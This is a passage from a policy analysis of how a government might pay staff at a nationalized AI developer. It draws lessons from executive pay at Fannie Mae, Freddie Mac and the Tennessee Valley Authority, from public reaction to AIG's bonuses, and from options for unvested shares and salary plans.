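FHFA decided to pay executives entirely in cash because company shares might never be worth anything, and large grants of very cheap stock would have rewarded executives for taking large risks. To encourage them to stay, FHFA held back part of each executive's salary for a year and paid it only to those who still worked there. It set a target of $6 million a year for each chief executive, less than half the earlier target, and cut executive officers' target pay by 40% on average.

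Turnover rose, though not immediately. By late 2011, Freddie Mac's voluntary turnover was more than 13% a year, compared with a five-year average of 8.5%. Fannie Mae's had risen from a little over 6% to about 11%. Five of Freddie Mac's 16 executive officers had left since January. Outside candidates worried about the companies' future and the lack of shares.

These figures don't isolate the effect of pay, because they cover all staff while the 40% cut applied to executives, and because almost everyone expected both companies to be abolished eventually. Even Freddie Mac's higher rate was below the 19% that one analysis found among Meta's AI researchers. FHFA's inspector general later examined the staff who managed the companies' investments and found that the problem had eased for now, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OIG*.

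DeMarco was testifying because newspapers had reported $12.8 million in "bonuses" for 2010. He explained that $7.5 million of this was deferred salary. He also argued that sudden cuts would cost taxpayers money, because the best people would leave first. An extra loss of one hundredth of a percent on the companies' $5 trillion of assets and liabilities would be $500 million, nearly 40 times the disputed payments. But almost any salary looks small next to $5 trillion, so this argument has the same weakness as the defense of AIG's bonuses.

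DeMarco's argument about fairness applies more directly to an AI developer. He thought the government could reduce future pay, because employees could then decide whether to stay, but should honor what it had already promised. He also warned against assuming that staff would accept government salaries: "The people who are there now did not choose government jobs."

### How Congress limited the chief executives' pay

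In 2012 FHFA abolished bonuses at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and cut most executives' total pay by another 10%. The new plan, described in FHFA's *Executive Compensation*, consists of a base salary and a deferred salary. Executives can lose deferred salary worth up to 30% of their total pay if they or their company miss performance goals. The STOCK Act, passed the same year, banned bonuses for senior executives while the companies remained in conservatorship.

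The new plan also takes less from people who leave. Under the general rule, an executive who resigned at the end of January 2027 would lose 24% of the fixed deferred salary earned in 2026, or 2% for each of the 12 months remaining until January 31, 2028. On $1 million, the loss would be $240,000. Under the earlier plan, someone who resigned normally lost everything still unpaid.

The chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac earned $600,000 a year from 2012. In 2015 FHFA's director, Mel Watt, let the companies propose up to about $7.26 million, the 25th percentile for comparable jobs, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New Legislation Seeks to Limit GSE Exec Salaries* (2015). The companies settled on packages of up to $4 million. American Banker reported that Fannie Mae's chief executive would get a $750,000 base salary, over $2 million in deferred pay and up to $1.2 million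 for performance.

The raises were modest by market standards, since three-quarters of comparable chief executives earned more than $7.26 million. Congress reversed them within five months, even though the two companies had by then paid the Treasury more in dividends than they had received in aid. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill to Reverse GSE Salary Raise Passes Unananimously* (2015) reported that the Senate acted by unanimous consent. In a House speech reproduced by Vote Smart, a supporter of the bill called the companies' bailout the costliest of the crisis, at almost $200 billion.

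The U.S. *Equity in Government Compensation Act of 2015* returned both chief executives to their earlier pay, which "may not thereafter be increased" during conservatorship. It also stated that they were not federal employees. It did not limit anyone else's pay.

Fannie Mae's board took advantage of that in 2018, when its chief executive was preparing to leave. The FHFA Office of Inspector General (2019) found that the board blamed the likely departure largely on the limit, without offering any data. The board proposed splitting the job in two. A president would run daily operations for at least $3.25 million, which the board's candidate already earned as chief financial officer. The new chief executive's pay would stay at $600,000. American Banker's *FHFA allowed GSEs to circumvent salary cap* reports that Freddie Mac also split the job.

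In 2017, 34 people at Fannie Mae earned more than the chief executive, and nine earned more than $1 million. Congress had acted only against the most visible salaries, which is encouraging for a state that needs expensive specialists. Inside Mortgage Finance's *OIG Memo Cites ‘Deficiencies’ In FHFA Oversight of GSE Pay* (2014) reported that FHFA had also given little attention to the pay of scores of vice presidents and directors.

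But less visible payments can still draw complaints. In 2021 a whistleblower complained about a $250,000 retention award for one Fannie Mae executive, and FHFA stopped the award, according to National Mortgage News' *Oversight of GSE compensation fell short, inspector general finds*. The companies can still offer retention awards to key employees if FHFA approves. A state-run AI developer might need hundreds of awards, each several times the size of the one FHFA stopped.

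### How the Tennessee Valley Authority sets pay

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplies electricity to more than 10 million people in seven states. Congress created it in 1933, and the federal government owns all of it. The president appoints its nine board members with the Senate's consent. The law requires the board to base pay on an annual survey of similar jobs in private industry, public utilities and government. It has usually aimed to pay most executives near the median.

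TVA can't issue shares, so it gives executives cash awards that work somewhat like unvested stock. In November 2025 the board approved these targets for its chief executive, Don Moul:

| Part of the package | Target for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Salary | $1.20 million |
| Annual incentive | $1.32 million |
| Award for three-year performance | $2.45 million |
| Retention award, paid in three yearly instalments | $1.05 million |
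| Total | $6.02 million |

A nationalized AI developer could easily copy the retention award, but the award's value would be fixed from the start, so it couldn't grow as Anthropic's shares did.

TVA's pay became a national issue in August 2020, when President Trump fired the board's chair and another member. His main complaint was that TVA was outsourcing technology jobs to companies that used foreign workers, but he also attacked the pay of its chief executive, Jeff Lyash. He put it at $8 million and wanted to cap it at $500,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair* (2020). WKNO FM's *Trump Fires TVA Board Chair, Criticizes CEO Pay* (2020) reported that TVA had planned to outsource a fifth of its information technology jobs to save money. The chief executive's pay was harder to defend while employees were losing their jobs.

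The board ordered an independent review and used the findings to justify a raise in 2021. The raise moved Lyash's pay from 37% below the market median to 28% below, the Daily Journal reported, an increase of about 14% if the median stayed the same. By 2024 his total pay had passed $10.5 million, according to *America's largest public utility just appointed a new CEO* (Mattise, 2025). The review gave the board a good argument for paying more, but it did not persuade the people who objected.

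In March 2026, Trump returned to the subject in a memorandum to the board, *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (White House, 2026). He proposed limiting any employee's total pay, including incentives, to $500,000. He compared TVA's executives with the president, who earns $400,000, and with the highest-paid governor, who earns about $254,000. He also told the board to give government salaries more weight in the annual survey. That could matter more than the limit, because changing the comparison group changes what counts as the market rate.

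The memorandum left the decision to the board and recommended the limit only for new pay arrangements. Camacho (2026), in *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace*, reported that the limit would cut the pay of more than 200 employees, and Moul's by over 90%. Three weeks after the memorandum, Moul announced that he would resign. Pay may have been the reason, but the timing does not prove it.

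TVA cut 15 executive posts, halted a retirement plan and froze executive pay to save over $153 million in the short term, Energy Central reported in May. It planned to keep using market medians as a guide rather than set a fixed limit. But according to Dassow (2026), in *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B*, the new chief executive, Mike Skaggs, earns a $500,000 salary and can earn another $499,000 for performance. That total is the lowest for any TVA chief executive since Congress created the post in 2006. The salary matches Trump's figure, but the possible total is about twice what the memorandum recommended.

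TVA could still find a capable leader at that price. Skaggs came out of retirement after 40 years in the industry, and the board praised the utility's performance when it kept him on in November, as West Kentucky Star's *TVA solidifies leadership team* reported. An AI developer might persuade one wealthy veteran to run it on similar terms, but hundreds of mid-career researchers would be much harder to recruit that way.

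### What the public said about AIG

Gallup asked Americans about AIG's bonuses in March 2009, as the news was breaking. *Outraged Americans Want AIG Bonus Money Recovered* (Morales, 2009) reported that 76% wanted the government to block or recover the money. Only 17% said it shouldn't intervene, according to Talking Points Memo's *Poll*, and 59% described themselves as outraged. Democrats were the most likely to want action, at 83%, but 67% of Republicans did too.

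CBS News' *AIG Bonuses, the President and Congress* (2009) found that most people thought AIG could have avoided paying the bonuses. AIG's lawyers had told the company it had to pay them, but that defense apparently convinced few people. Rasmussen Reports (2009) found that 57% of voters supported a 90% tax on bonuses at AIG and other bailed-out companies. The House had hastily passed a tax at that rate days before.

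The anger was about more than bailouts. In June, when Gallup asked about executive pay beyond AIG, 59% of Americans favored government action to limit it. The drop from 76% is hard to interpret because the questions differed.

All these polls concerned executives or bailed-out companies. A government planning to take over an AI developer would need to ask about scientists at a profitable company that it had chosen to control. It should test specific amounts, since someone who accepts $500,000 for a researcher may still object to $3 million. It should also mention the harm from losing staff in some versions of the question, to see whether that changes people's answers.

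### What provokes or calms opposition

Blame for a loss makes high pay much harder to defend. In another Gallup poll in March 2009, 46% of Americans held AIG's executives most responsible for the bonuses, far more than blamed Congress, Obama or Treasury Secretary Geithner. But new managers at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also faced hostility, although DeMarco pointed out that they hadn't caused the losses. TVA's pay drew criticism too, even though TVA wasn't being rescued. AI researchers could therefore expect criticism even if their company had been doing well, particularly once someone compared their salaries with the president's.

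Paying the salaries from the developer's own revenue would make them only slightly more acceptable to the public. TVA has long pointed out that its customers, not taxpayers, fund its payroll, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that pay limits protected "ratepayer funds" as well. Criticism of high pay also crosses party lines. Latitude Media reported that governors in Maryland, New Jersey and New York have endorsed limits on chief executives' pay at private utilities.

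Early disclosure might prevent the kind of anger AIG caused, when officials had known about the payments for months and the public learned of them only as the money went out. Paul Light, a professor of public service, told NBC DFW that people who knew nothing about credit default swaps still understood bonuses. People who know nothing about AI models would likewise understand a researcher being paid $3 million. Publishing the amount early gives people time to object before anyone is relying on the money, but it doesn't make them like the amount. TVA disclosed its executives' pay every year and still faced attacks.

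A government can avoid paying people who leave. AIG struggled to explain why it made retention payments to people who had already left. FHFA avoided that problem by refusing severance and requiring executives to stay to receive their deferred salary. An AI developer could adopt the same rules, with exceptions for death, disability and jobs the government eliminates.

Politicians can overrule or remove the officials who set pay. Watt had legal authority to approve the raises for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Congress overturned them. TVA's board has legal authority over pay, but the president can fire its members. A pay committee at an AI developer would be more secure if Congress had approved its method and maximum pay in advance, and more secure still if members of both parties had voted for them.

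Including ordinary staff seems to help only when the individual amounts are modest. AIG's plan covered the whole unit, but its average payment was over $400,000. In November 2026, TVA's performance payments to 10,466 employees exceeded the target by $172 million (Dassow, 2026, *TVA employees make $172M above target as utility exceeds goals*). That excess alone was larger than the AIG payments that led to the House vote, but it averaged only about $16,400 per person. TVA declined to disclose the total or the median, which could cause a problem if a large share turns out to have gone to managers.

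### What could happen to unvested shares

The most expensive pay decision might come on the first day of a takeover, when the government has to decide what to do about shares that employees haven't yet earned. Take the earlier example of an employee halfway through a four-year grant, with 20,000 unvested shares worth $1.66 million at the listing price. The government has roughly five options:

| Treatment | What the employee gets | Effect on staying | Legal exposure |
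|---|---|---|---|
| Continued vesting | 20,000 shares over two years | Strong if the shares keep their value | Low, unless the employee joins a federal agency and conflict-of-interest rules require a sale |
| Early vesting | All 20,000 shares now | Removes this reason to stay | Low from staff; other shareholders may object |
| Cash replacement | $1.66 million over two years | Strong until the last payment | Disputes over the price |
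| Deferred notes | A promise of $1.66 million plus interest, perhaps in five years | Strong only if people who leave lose the note | Claims for breach of contract if the government doesn't pay |
| Cancellation | Nothing | Gives the employee a reason to leave | Highest |

Continued vesting requires the least change, but it depends on the company still having shares that people want. Employees at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have kept every share they were due and still had almost nothing. Early vesting is simple and generous, but the government would pay the most to people who could then resign immediately. A common compromise in private takeovers is to vest shares early only for employees the new owner dismisses.

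Replacing share awards with cash would probably retain staff best for the first two or three years. The employee in the example would lose $830,000 by resigning after one year. But the payout would depend heavily on the share price used for the conversion. If rumors of a takeover halved the price to $41.50, the award would be worth $830,000 in total, and employees would argue that the government had caused the drop. Using an average price from several months before the first public discussion of a takeover would reduce that problem.

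Deferred notes would spread the cost and could hold people for longer, but employees would have to trust several future Congresses to honor them. If employees could keep the notes after resigning, they would have little reason to stay, as with the salary stock at bailed-out companies. If they forfeited the notes by leaving, the notes would effectively be large retention payments, and DeMarco's experience with the "bonuses" suggests that calling them notes wouldn't protect them.

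The legal risk of cancellation depends on how the government takes control and on the terms of the share plan. Many plans let the board decide how to treat unvested awards when the company is sold, and some let it cancel them without payment. A forced takeover might not meet a plan's definition of a sale. If the company broke its contracts by cancelling awards, employees could sue it for damages.

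If Congress canceled the awards by law, employees could claim that it had taken their property without the compensation the Constitution requires. They might lose, because an unvested share is a conditional promise from the company rather than property the employee already owns. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled against a buyer who lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the mill's output. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract, not taken it. A court could treat a promise of shares similarly, but a government win would not give the researchers a reason to stay.

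Replacing the staff's unvested shares and options could cost much more than the annual payroll. Staff hold $232 billion in Anthropic shares and options. If a quarter of that were unvested (an invented proportion), replacing it would cost $58 billion, or $14.5 billion a year for four years.

The public might more readily accept the $58 billion for employees if the government bought the whole company. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, so the $58 billion would be only about 4% of the total, and employees would get the same price per share as other owners. If the government took control without buying the company, the $58 billion would be a separate payment to some very well-paid people, and Congress would probably treat it that way.

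### Three plans for 5,300 people

Once it had dealt with the old shares, the government would have to choose a regular pay plan. These are three possibilities for a developer of Anthropic's size. The first uses the average employee cost from Kabir's reporting, while the other two are illustrations with invented salaries:

| Plan | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match the current average | 5,300 × $1.28 million | $6.8 billion |
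| Illustration: the same pay for everyone | 5,300 × $200,000 | $1.1 billion |
| Illustration: more for critical staff | 500 × $3 million, plus 4,800 × $400,000 | $3.4 billion |

Matching current pay would keep the most people. The government could distribute the $6.8 billion as the company does now, with senior researchers getting more than support staff. But it would be offering cash instead of shares that might multiply in value, and employees who are already rich might leave anyway. The company could afford this pay while it kept selling its models, since its compensation expense was about 10% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

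This plan would be very hard to sustain politically. Congress reversed raises for two chief executives in 2015, and the proposed TVA limit would have affected about 200 people. This plan would probably pay thousands of employees more than $500,000. Supporters would also have to defend total pay every year, including years when the models fell short of expectations.

Paying everyone $200,000 would attract the least criticism. That is half the president's salary and close to the ordinary federal ceiling. It would also cut average compensation by about 84%, so the developer would probably lose most of the researchers who had good offers elsewhere. A government could reasonably choose this plan if it controlled all the leading developers or wanted this one to do less. If the developer had to keep up with private rivals, saving $5.7 billion a year would not be worth losing those researchers.

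The plan with two pay levels puts the money where departures would do the most damage, but the laboratory could still lose many of the other 4,800 employees. If the critical 500 already cost $3 million each on average, the rest cost about $1.1 million each, so paying them $400,000 would be a cut of about 64%. The gap would also cause trouble inside the laboratory, because the researcher ranked 501st would earn $2.6 million less than the one ranked 500th, even if their abilities were nearly equal. Several pay levels would be fairer, but they would raise the total cost or reduce the top group's pay.

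Fannie Mae's pay offers a little support for the $3 million salaries. FHFA approved roughly that much for senior executives years after the takeover, and dozens of Fannie Mae employees earned more than its chief executive. But only nine people there earned more than $1 million in 2017, so paying 500 people $3 million would go far beyond what Congress has tolerated. A smaller group would be easier to defend. Paying $3 million to 100 people and $400,000 to the other 5,200 would cost about $2.4 billion, but many of the few hundred researchers a state would most want to keep would not get the higher salary.

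The government could make the high salaries more effective and easier to defend by deferring most of the money. Suppose that for each year's work, an essential researcher received $1 million immediately and $2 million two years later, provided they were still there. Once the plan had run for two years, someone who resigned would give up $4 million. That is a much stronger reason to stay than a $3 million annual salary paid monthly, and the government would never have to explain a retention payment to someone who left.

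The developer's chief executive could earn far less than the researchers, perhaps $500,000, as at TVA. This would save almost nothing, but critics tend to look at that salary first. It would also mean dropping the Los Alamos rule that caps everyone else's reimbursed salary at the director's.

Deferral works only if the researchers believe they will get the money. Congress could write the payments into the takeover law and set aside the funds in advance, which would make it harder for a later administration to withhold them. Congress could still tax the payments, as the House tried to do with bonuses in 2009. Researchers who remembered this would value the delayed $2 million at less than its full amount, and some would ask for more of it up front.
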